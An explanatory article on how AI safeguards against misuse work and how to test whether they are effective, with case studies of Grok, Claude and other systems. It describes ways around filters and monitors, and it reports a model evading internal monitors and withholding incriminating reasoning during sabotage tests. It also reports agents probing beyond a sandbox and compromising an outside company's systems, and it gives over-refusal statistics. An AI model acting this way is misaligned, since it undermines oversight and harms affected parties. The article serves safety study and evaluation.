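# Safeguards in AI systems: what makes a guardrail effective and how to test for one

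## What is a safeguard in an AI system?

A safeguard, or guardrail, in an AI system is a measure meant to stop the system from giving harmful help or taking forbidden actions. A chatbot that can teach a student organic chemistry can probably also teach some of it to a person who wants to poison someone. Developers add safeguards so that the chatbot helps the student without helping the poisoner. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. It traced much of the problem to generative AI's inability to easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

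An AI system that runs programs or sends emails can also cause harm without a malicious user, by doing something nobody asked for. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, treats malicious use and unrequested actions as separate routes to serious damage and describes safeguards for each.

Safeguards also sit in different parts of an AI system. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, uses "model" for the trained neural network and "system" for the larger whole that includes it, such as a chatbot with user accounts. Some safeguards change the network itself, while others are separate programs or people around it. A sound test of the model alone can therefore cover only part of what a user would encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, notes that OpenAI ran some of them without the safeguards it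 uses in the product, so those results measure only one layer.

### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose a man asks a popular chatbot for instructions for making a nerve agent. Companies handle such requests differently, but *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes most of the layers of safeguards that could apply to his message. It is a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of practice among its member AI developers.

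The earliest safeguards apply to the account. A company can verify identities, restrict access by country, or reserve riskier capabilities for customers it has vetted. These checks cover who is asking but not what they ask, so someone with a clean record can pass them whatever the request, as can someone using a friend's account. Some companies also use account information in later safeguards. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests about hacking.

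Then an input filter checks the message. The filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. A developer can build one by giving a general language model a simple instruction ("Does the text contain harmful content?") or by training a model for the task. A specially trained model takes longer to develop but tends to run faster and cost less to run. Many classifiers produce a probability that the message is harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it.

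A filter should easily catch a blunt request for a nerve agent, but the Frontier Model Forum warned that it can miss a request that the user has split into steps or spread over several accounts, because no single piece looks harmful. A filter can also be less capable than the model it protects. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, pointed out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a user and a chatbot may be able to converse in a language that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

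If the filter lets the message through, it reaches the model, which may refuse. Developers train the model to do this by showing it examples of good refusals and by rewarding responses preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles. The model can use the whole conversation, which some filters cannot. The weakness of refusal training is that it changes the model's behaviour without removing information it has already learned. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that refuses a direct request may comply when the user rephrases it or embeds it in a different context, and further training on as few as several dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals. Stronger refusal training may also make the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

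For a sense of the size of the gap, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber attack prompts, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and it still leaves about one prompt in twelve that did not end in a refusal. (OpenAI chose these prompts to be adversarial, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic.)

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training text, which would leave the model with less to refuse. But much of the relevant biology and chemistry also makes the model useful to doctors and researchers. The model can also sometimes infer the missing material, or a user can paste it into the conversation.

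While the model writes its answer, monitors can check data that the user never sees. As a neural network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether, for example, the content is harmful. Probes need little extra computation, because the network computes the activations anyway, and they can flag a problem even when the text looks innocent. They generally need retraining for every new version of the model, and a probe that works on its training examples may do worse on the more complicated ones from real users.

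Another kind of monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the working notes that many current models write before they answer. It fails if the notes don't reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Those results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that evasion is possible but not that it happens in normal use.

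An output filter checks the model's answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it, so that the filter can cut the text off partway. It typically fails by missing an answer that looks harmless by itself but is harmful in light of the question. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes this weakness in the company's earlier safeguards, which judged inputs and outputs separately. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful attacks by more than half but raised computing costs by 50%.

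Suppose every layer so far has failed and the man has his instructions. The remaining layers can't take them back, but they can limit what he gets next. Logs let the company look for patterns that a filter working on one message at a time would miss, and find gaps in its filters. Human reviewers are better than software at ambiguous cases, but they are slow and few, and users may reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations. Reviewers also tend to look at what an automated classifier has flagged, so they may never see a request that slipped past every classifier. If the company does catch the man, it can suspend his account and, in severe cases, tell the police. He can then try to open another account, and the company must again rely on its identity checks to stop him.

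### Limits on agents

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps and with little supervision. Checking text for harmful content isn't enough to safeguard an agent, because a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not anyone wanted the folder deleted. Developers therefore also restrict what the agent can do.

An agent that handles invoices, for example, might have permission to read one folder and write to no others. An approval step might require a person to confirm each payment, and the agent might run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to files and networks. The main attraction of such limits, as the Frontier Model Forum noted, is that they can contain the damage when other safeguards fail. An agent without access to the bank account cannot empty it, whatever instructions it has received and however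 it has interpreted them, so this protection does not depend on a classifier recognising a problem.

The limits fail in more mundane ways, such as when someone grants overly broad permissions because narrow ones are a nuisance, or approves a request without reading it after approving many others. In OpenAI's products, when a monitor detects signs that Astra is acting without authorisation, it can pause the task and ask the user to review the action. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops instead. Asking the user is a sensible check on an agent that has misunderstood its task, but it doesn't protect against a user who wants the harmful action to happen.

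Sandboxes also matter for testing, because testers need a safe place to find out whether a model can break into computers. But isolation is a matter of degree. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which staff put an open-source agent in a sandbox on their own research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified the Institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. In a more serious case, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised an outside company's systems.

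### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards against misuse into three kinds as part of a five-step evaluation process. System safeguards, such as trained refusal, filters, probes and reasoning monitors, prevent people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards, including identity checks and bans, keep people who might misuse the system from using it at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time.

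Maintenance is easy to overlook because it happens outside the processing of individual requests. It includes paying outsiders to report ways around the filters, fixing what they find, and rerunning old attacks after every update to check that they still fail. Without maintenance, a filter may become useless within months, once somebody has posted a way around it online.

The Institute's scheme leaves out security against theft of the model, though most of the safeguards above depend on it because they work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, for anyone to download. The AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from these open-weight models, that users can switch off any additional monitor, and that the developer can't patch copies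 people have already downloaded.

### The vocabulary of attacks and tests

Five terms recur in writing about safeguards. A harmless example helps explain them: a school runs a tutoring chatbot that gives hints on homework but must never give the final answer.

A threat actor is the kind of person or group that a safeguard is meant to stop, described by skill, time, money and access. For the school, this might be a fourteen-year-old with an ordinary pupil account, one free evening and no programming experience. A safeguard that stops her may well not stop an older pupil who can program and has a month to try, so the claim that the tutor is safe means little unless the school specifies which kind of pupil it has in mind.

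A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose an AI tutor is meant to withhold homework answers, but a pupil writes that she is a teacher checking the answer key, and the tutor gives her the answer to question 7. If she can paste the same text in front of nearly any homework question and get the answer, that text is a universal jailbreak. Universal jailbreaks are a much greater worry because only one person has to find one and everyone else can copy it.

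Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. The school might ask two sixth-formers to spend a week trying to extract answers and write down everything that worked.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. If the tutor gets half the problems in a maths exam right when someone simply pastes them in, and four-fifths right with a calculator and room for working, the higher figure is the better estimate of its ability. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave to a leading model, and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself.

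### Why layers help only if they fail independently

How well many layers protect a system depends on how often they all fail at once, so modest reliability in each layer may not be enough. Safety engineers often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese: every slice has holes, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up.

Take two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests, where either filter can block a request by itself. The share that gets past both is

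P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If the filters fail independently, B still misses 10% of the requests that A missed, so 1% of requests get through both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. If B misses half of what A missed, 5% get through. Each filter measured separately has a 10% miss rate in all three cases, so one has to test the filters together to find out which case applies.

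Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent, and with probability 0.1 if their failures are perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods for making AI systems behave well in the first place, such as training on human feedback, against seven ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these failures. Their analysis was theoretical and included no measurements. An earlier paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), also warned that safety methods with uncorrelated failures may be hard to find.

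Filters can fail together when they share a component. Two classifiers built on the same small language model, for example, will probably both fail on a language that model never learned. Layers that work on different material are more likely to fail separately. Anthropic found some evidence for this in its own testing, where a probe on a model's activations and a classifier reading the text each caught things the other missed.

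How a developer connects the layers also matters. In Anthropic's newer system, the probe screens all traffic and sends only the exchanges it flags to a second stage, which uses more compute and makes the decision. A harmful exchange now gets through if *either* stage misses it. If each stage independently misses 10%, the system misses 19% (10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%), which is worse than one filter alone. The arrangement makes sense only if the screening stage is very sensitive. It can be, because a false alarm there sends a harmless exchange to a second check instead of blocking it. If two filters can each block outright and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they may block nearly 2%. Anthropic reported that its two-stage system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic and added roughly 1% to computing costs.

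These calculations assume that harmful requests arrive at random, which isn't true of requests from attackers. Someone who gets a request past the input filter will keep adjusting it until it passes the other layers too, so a 1% miss rate on a fixed sample doesn't mean that a patient attacker will fail 99 times in 100. A company can also truthfully describe five layers of protection when a given request will meet only two of them. The AI Security Institute found that some monitoring models cover only one category of harm, often biological weapons, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside that category.

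## What separates an effective safeguard from a nominal one?

A safeguard is effective if someone has shown that, in the system people actually use, it stops a stated kind of actor from causing a stated harm, or makes that harm much harder to cause. It is nominal if a company has announced or installed it but nobody has shown that it changes what a determined user or an AI agent can do. For example, a company can install filters, train its model to refuse and hire reviewers without knowing whether any of these would stop someone who wants a nerve agent. A nominal safeguard may still work, since the term means only that its effect hasn't been shown.

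To show that a safeguard is effective, a developer needs to state the harm it is meant to prevent and the threat actor, measure how the safeguard changes what that actor achieves, cover every route to the model, and maintain the safeguard.

### How a safeguard becomes nominal

Testers don't know what to try unless they know which harms a safeguard is meant to prevent. Developers differ a lot in the harms they name. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and automated AI research, while Cohere's covers harms including malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. A tester who found that Cohere's safeguards fully met its policy would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether they prevent the model from helping someone make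 nerve agents.

Unless the developer names the threat actor a safeguard is meant to stop, nobody can say whether a successful attack shows that it failed. The developer can dismiss the attack as the work of an expert, and a critic can treat a national laboratory's success as proof that the safeguard is useless. Several developers' policies name a threat actor. In the version of its policy that METR used, Anthropic set one threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one at substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A filter that stops the first group might delay a state programme by only a few hours.

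A safeguard must be measured by its effect on attackers. The share of messages blocked is easier to measure, but it can be high even when attackers get what they want. If an attacker needs ten pieces of information and gets each one on the twentieth attempt, the system has blocked 95% of the attacker's messages but still provided all ten pieces.

Attackers can also choose how they access a model. xAI sells Grok 4.6 through its own API, a coding agent, the code editor Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office and several resellers. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that xAI adds filters for biological and chemical weapons "on some deployment surfaces". An attacker would look for the surfaces without those filters, or could try to steal the model's weights.

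A safeguard needs upkeep even if nobody changes it, because the parts of an attack that don't involve AI may get easier, as the AI Security Institute noted. If a supplier starts selling a ready-made version of an ingredient that used to be hard to produce, a filter that once stopped attackers may no longer stop them, even though it blocks the same things as before.

### Turning a rule into a requirement that can fail

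A developer can use the Institute's five-step process to work through these conditions. It might start with a rule in its usage policy that bans using the model for cyber attacks. The rule gives the company grounds to close an account, but no test can prove it false, because it still applies however often users break it.

The process begins with the requirement. The AI Security Institute would have the developer turn the rule into a demand on the safeguards, which must prevent users from being able to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. It also recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions. This is much better, but "prevent" still needs a number before a test can fail it. With invented figures, a finished version might read:

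> A person with a computer science degree, no hacking experience, an ordinary paid account and two weeks must not be able to break into more than two of ten practice networks with the model's help, no matter which product they use to access it.

Whether two networks is a demanding limit depends on what such people could do otherwise. Say they break into one network without AI, and six with a version of the model that has no safeguards. The uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the AI system than with the means they had already, is then five networks for the unprotected model. The requirement allows an uplift of one. So the safeguards must remove at least this share of it:

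(6 − 2) / (6 − 1) = 80%

If the testers get into five networks, the safeguards have removed only (6 − 5) / (6 − 1) = 20% of the uplift, so they have failed no matter how many of the testers' messages the model refused.

A developer could pass this test by making the model refuse anything to do with computers, so it would be sensible to also limit wrongly blocked requests. xAI measures both kinds of error in an internal cyber test, and reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused and refused none of the harmless tasks.

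Next, the developer lists its safeguards. For the cyber requirement, these might be trained refusals, a classifier that looks for requests to write attack code, identity checks for security professionals who want fuller access, and a team that fixes newly discovered jailbreaks. Recording which safeguards run in which product makes gaps easy to see. The Institute accepts that the developer need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved.

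The developer then gathers evidence, which can come from red-teaming the safeguards together or one at a time, running them on existing sets of requests, or using AI to search for weaknesses automatically. The Institute wants third parties either to gather this evidence or to assess the developer's. In the cyber example, the trial on practice networks provides direct evidence on whether the safeguards meet the requirement, while refusal rates mostly help to explain the trial's result. Without a requirement to connect them, test results can accumulate without informing any decision. For this reason, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, called existing evaluations "a patchwork of evidence" and proposed tying them together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

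The developer also needs a plan for retesting. It can set fixed dates, but some events should prompt an earlier test. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment at least once a year and lists possible triggers for smaller ones, including an updated model and a serious incident. The AI Security Institute also watches for developments outside the company, such as new software for running agents or a newly published way around safeguards. Either could invalidate last month's result on the practice networks even if the model hasn't changed.

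Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are sufficient, and writes down why. The Institute suggests sharing this justification with outsiders for criticism and perhaps publishing a redacted version. The order of the steps matters because a developer that writes its requirement after seeing the results can always write one that it has met. Even in the right order, a developer can still choose a lenient requirement, but anyone allowed to read the requirement can see that it is lenient.

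### When safeguards became the main argument

Developers used to have less need for effective safeguards, because they could argue that their models were too weak to be dangerous. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how to make this "inability argument" about cyber attacks. If the argument succeeds, it hardly matters whether the filters work, because the model can't give much help to someone who gets past them.

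This changed in 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists four companies that had begun to say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities: Anthropic in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind and xAI in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. The companies said these models could substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They now argued that the models were safe because classifiers blocked harmful answers and security measures kept extremists from stealing the weights.

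xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the version of Grok 4 sold to developers scored 60% on the text questions of a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which human experts score 22%. A high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model can guide someone through building a weapon, but it makes it difficult to claim with confidence, as the older argument did, that models are too weak to help.

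A safety argument that rests on safeguards has no support if those safeguards are nominal. Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its own. He was more sceptical about safeguards against the theft of model weights. Anthropic's security standard, for example, did not cover insiders who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. He objected that there are probably many such insiders, and that an outsider can often get in by hacking one of them.

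(Under his post, a reader named Kaj Sotala described Claude breaking off in mid-sentence while explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. He guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered a biology filter. This is a nuisance for novelists, but it does suggest that the filter was switched on.)

Developers still use some inability arguments. In the Grok 4 card, xAI relied on filters for biology and chemistry but considered ordinary refusals sufficient for cyber attacks, because it judged models to be much weaker hackers than human professionals. By June 2026, xAI had accepted that frontier models could give meaningful uplift in writing attack code and planning operations. In biology, however, it has moved partly toward an inability argument, claiming that Grok 4.6 scores below the company's safety thresholds and that this indicates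 limited uplift "for an already-trained actor". That may be true of a trained virologist, but it doesn't show how much the model could help a novice, who has more to gain from good instructions.

### Grok 4 and the plain request

xAI's safety claims for Grok 4 also show how a safeguard can have excellent test results and still be hard to believe in. On 20 August 2025, xAI reported that the model answered none of the harmful queries in its test set, and at most 1% when testers added a jailbreak. The set held thousands of queries in six languages. The company also said that it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons in all its products. A week later, Stein-Perlman reported that the model did not refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin, a nerve agent.

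Both reports could be accurate. xAI built its test from queries "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes, and instructed the model to refuse such queries. Someone who only asks for a procedure hasn't stated any intent. In a follow-up post, AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman suggested that the test set might contain only queries that openly express a wish to do harm. If so, xAI had mostly measured whether Grok refuses users who state their criminal intent.

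Stein-Perlman also allowed for a more charitable explanation, that xAI might have intended the gap and built safeguards that were "narrow but effective". This is a fair caveat, since a developer might choose to leave chemistry from old textbooks unblocked and concentrate on the steps where would-be poisoners get stuck. Stein-Perlman also didn't assess whether Grok's answer would have worked. But xAI had said that its filters covered "detailed information or substantial assistance" on critical steps towards such weapons, which seems to include a detailed synthesis procedure. Because xAI didn't publish what the filters should and shouldn't block, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard was narrow by design or broken.

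xAI did have a numerical requirement. Its policy at the time called for an answer rate below one in twenty on restricted queries. A test can fail this, which puts it ahead of a bare promise. But AI Lab Watch pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied to queries with jailbreaks. The more serious problem is that the limit is an average over a fixed list, which a single universal jailbreak would make irrelevant.

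Written requirements are still useful, because outsiders can catch a company breaking them. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the journalist Rocket Drew used xAI's own documents to report that it had released Grok Code Fast 1 in violation of its new policy.

xAI has changed its safeguards considerably since then. About a week after the sarin test, the same request no longer worked. Quick checks by AI Lab Watch suggested that an input filter now caught certain words and that the model sometimes refused by itself. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a fixed reminder of the company's safety policy that it places before outside developers' instructions. In November, xAI (2025) reported training the filters for Grok 4.1 on both synthetic and real data and using Grok to attack them. However, it reused the refusal test from Grok 4, so any gap in that test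 remained.

By August 2026, xAI had also changed the test. For Grok 4.6, it used harmful queries whose intent ranged from overt to well hidden, and reported that the model complied with 0.93% of them. The compliance rate on xAI's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but the rate on StrongREJECT, a separate set of harmful requests, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

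Outside tests have produced more mixed results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every domain tested. This is compatible with xAI's figure of 0.73% for the same model, because the average across a large set of attacks can be low even when one of them works nearly every time.

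LatchBio, an outside tester, gave Grok 4.6 46 dangerous biology tasks disguised as ordinary research, along with routine tasks. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the model refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio found a significant improvement over the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested, and attributed nearly all the refusals to the model's own reasoning.

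These tests are much harder than a plain request for sarin, and the old example no longer fairly describes xAI's safeguards. But the model failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised tasks. Because the filters caused few of the refusals, the result is weak evidence of whether the filters would stop anyone.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

No safeguard stops everyone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it estimated that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000, and warned that an expert who learns from each attempt could do better. One could therefore object that an effective safeguard differs from a nominal one only in degree.

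A stated requirement sets how much a safeguard must withstand to count as effective. Every fire door burns through eventually, but an inspector can still reject one that is rated for thirty minutes and lasts only ten. Suppose a developer requires that an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit spend at least $1,000 to find a universal jailbreak. Grok 4.5 fails, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol pass. If the requirement is $1 million, Grok 4.5 still fails, but nobody yet knows whether the other two pass. Until someone runs a larger test, their safeguards are nominal with respect to that requirement, even though they're among the best available.

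This answers the objection, but a lot then depends on who chooses the number, and a developer has an incentive to choose an easy one. FAR.AI's response is a shared minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it built entirely from defences that developers already run in their products. A company will find it awkward to call the standard unreasonable when its competitors have already built the defences. The weakness is that the standard follows industry practice rather than the size of the harm, so if every developer had poor defences, poor defences would meet it. FAR.AI doesn't treat meeting the standard as proof that a model is secure.

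The right number can also change for reasons outside any one developer's control. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try another, and Stein-Perlman argued that a company need only keep its model from adding to what people can already get from open-weight, stolen or poorly protected models. In the practice-network example, suppose somebody releases a free model that lets the same people break into five of the ten networks. No safeguard on the original model could then limit them to two. The developer would have to rewrite its requirement, and could at most require its safeguards to keep its own model from helping them break into a sixth.

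## What does a fixed set of test requests show?

To run a fixed set of test requests, the tester sends the system some requests it should refuse and others it should answer, then grades the replies. The wording of the requests stays the same however the system responds, whereas in adaptive testing the tester keeps adjusting a failed request until it works. A trial with volunteers and practice networks takes weeks, but a computer can work through a fixed set in hours, so a developer can repeat the test on every new model and an outsider can run it on many models at once.

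The grades give two rates. The attack success rate measures how often harmful requests succeed:

attack success rate = harmful requests that ended in harmful help / all harmful requests sent

The false-positive rate measures how often the safeguards get in the way of harmless requests:

false-positive rate = harmless requests wrongly blocked / all harmless requests sent

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, ran 420 attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, each a conversation of several messages. It got the harmful content in full in 145 of them, an attack success rate of about 35%. The Centre warned that this figure combines results from systems that nearly always refuse with results from others that don't. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 109 of 500 harmless requests on sensitive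 subjects, a false-positive rate of 21.8%.

A tester needs both rates, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of requests the system handled correctly, but accuracy depends on the mix of requests. If 90 out of 100 requests are harmless, a filter that never blocks anything is 90% accurate.

### Why most of a good filter's flags can be wrong

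Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On a test set with 500 of each, it would raise about 478 flags, and 475 of them would be right. Now put the same filter in front of a chatbot that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

correct flags = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false flags = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

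The filter is as accurate as before, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Whether this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only blocks one reply, annoying 5,000 people in a million requests might be acceptable to stop 95 requests about nerve agents. If it suspends the account, it will do so over more than fifty innocent requests for every harmful one. If it sends flagged conversations to human reviewers, they would have to read about 54 to find a harmful one, and they'd probably start skimming.

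Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful requests, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the figure Anthropic reported for its two-stage system, would reduce the false flags to about 500 and raise the share of correct flags to 16%. The figure of 100 harmful requests in a million is invented. A test set can't be used to estimate the real figure, because the tester decides how many harmful requests to include.

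### Who grades the replies

Both rates depend on the grader, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful help. Some early tests identified refusals by searching replies for words such as "sorry". Knight and colleagues point out that a model may refuse in its first paragraph and do what the user asked in its second. A grader can also make the opposite mistake and count a reply as a success for the attacker because it sounds cooperative, even though its instructions wouldn't work.

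Knight and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tried to make grading more exact. For each harmful request, a human expert wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply names specific chemical precursors for explosives. Three language models answer each question about the reply, and the majority answer counts. The reply's risk score is the share of questions that get a yes, and the tested model's score is the average over all requests. This measure is finer than an attack success rate but harder to interpret. A score of 14 out of 100 could mean that the model fully answered one request in seven, or that it gave a little help with all of them.

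The three graders together agreed with human judgments 89% of the time. They caught 94% of what humans had marked as harmful, and humans disagreed with about 8% of what they flagged. That is good for an automated grader, but errors of this size can swamp the result for a strong safeguard. Take a grader that recognises 94% of harmful replies and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of replies are really harmful, the test will report

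0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5.9%,

nearly six times the true rate. If 60% are really harmful, it will report about 58%, which is close enough for most purposes. The better the safeguards, the more it matters that a person reads the replies the grader has marked. (A lenient grader that overlooks half the harmful replies would turn the true 1% into 0.5%, and a developer has less reason to go looking for that mistake.)

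### Do chatbots refuse plain requests?

Fixed sets work well for testing whether a system refuses people who barely hide what they want. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN tested this in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots and played out 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Half the scenarios were set in the US and half in Ireland, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. The supposed teenagers showed clear signs of distress and asked about past acts of violence, targets and weapons.

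About 75% of replies across all ten chatbots gave practical help, and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity helped in every reply and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT gave campus maps to a user interested in school violence. Claude did best, discouraging violence in 76% of cases.

These results are hard to blame on a clever attacker, because the threat actor was a child with no technical skill and the chatbots had access to the clues. Claude's result also makes it difficult for the other developers to argue that no system could have noticed.

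But the test measured whether chatbots notice danger in a conversation, not uplift. A school may well publish its own campus map, in which case a chatbot that provides it gives an attacker little extra help. The reported percentages also cover only would-be attackers, so a chatbot that refused every request for a school map, even from new pupils, would have scored well. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, so the results may not describe current models.

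A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a single try at each request can mislead. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, an earlier test of ChatGPT, CCDH wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse and sent each one 20 times. It classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. A prompt that gets a harmful reply one time in ten would probably look safe on a single try, but 20 tries would produce at least one harmful reply about 88% of the time. The 1,200 replies still come from only 60 prompts, so the test gives a precise estimate for those prompts but much weaker evidence about others.

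### Refusing too much is also a failure

Over-blocking is more than an inconvenience. The people it turns away, such as a doctor treating a poisoning, often have good reasons to ask about dangerous things, and some will presumably take the question to a model with weaker safeguards. Knight and colleagues add that broad refusals can create a false sense of security by hiding weaknesses that a better-phrased request would expose.

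Each of the 500 harmful requests is paired with a harmless one to test whether a model responds to the request itself or only to its subject. One harmful request is for a laboratory protocol for a nerve agent, identified by its systematic chemical name, and its harmless counterpart is for a protocol for aspirin. Another is for a modernised version of a famous 1950 robbery, including how the thieves would disable today's security systems, and its counterpart is only for an account of what happened. A model that responds only to the subject will do badly on either the harmful requests or the harmless ones.

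The test covers weapons, terrorism and crime, but leaves out hacking. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the test's leaderboard, combines the public requests with others that the company keeps private. It gives these scores, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45% |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89% |
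| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much worse risk score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but refused far fewer harmless questions. Anthropic had given up some protection to reduce those refusals, so either measure alone would give a misleading picture of how its safeguards had changed. Claude Opus 4 then did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both measures, which shows that improving one doesn't always worsen the other. These models are now old, and the lowest risk score on the leaderboard has since fallen to 8.24.

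A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about a fifth of the requests that experts had written to resemble harmful ones, but it surely refused a smaller share of everyday questions about recipes and spreadsheets. The calculation with a million requests requires the rate on ordinary traffic. The harder requests are more informative about whether a toxicologist can use the model at work.

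### When the filter may have seen the test

Many test sets are public so that other researchers can check and reuse them. Their contents can then end up in developers' training data, intentionally or not, which is called contamination. A filter trained on the test prompts may do well because it has already seen them, so its score is a poor measure of how it handles new ones.

A large drop in accuracy on unseen prompts would be the best-known sign of a problem. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available filter models on 1,445 English prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

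The two accuracies are hard to compare directly because the sets had different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through would get the harmless prompts right, so it would score far higher on the public set even if all the prompts were new to it.

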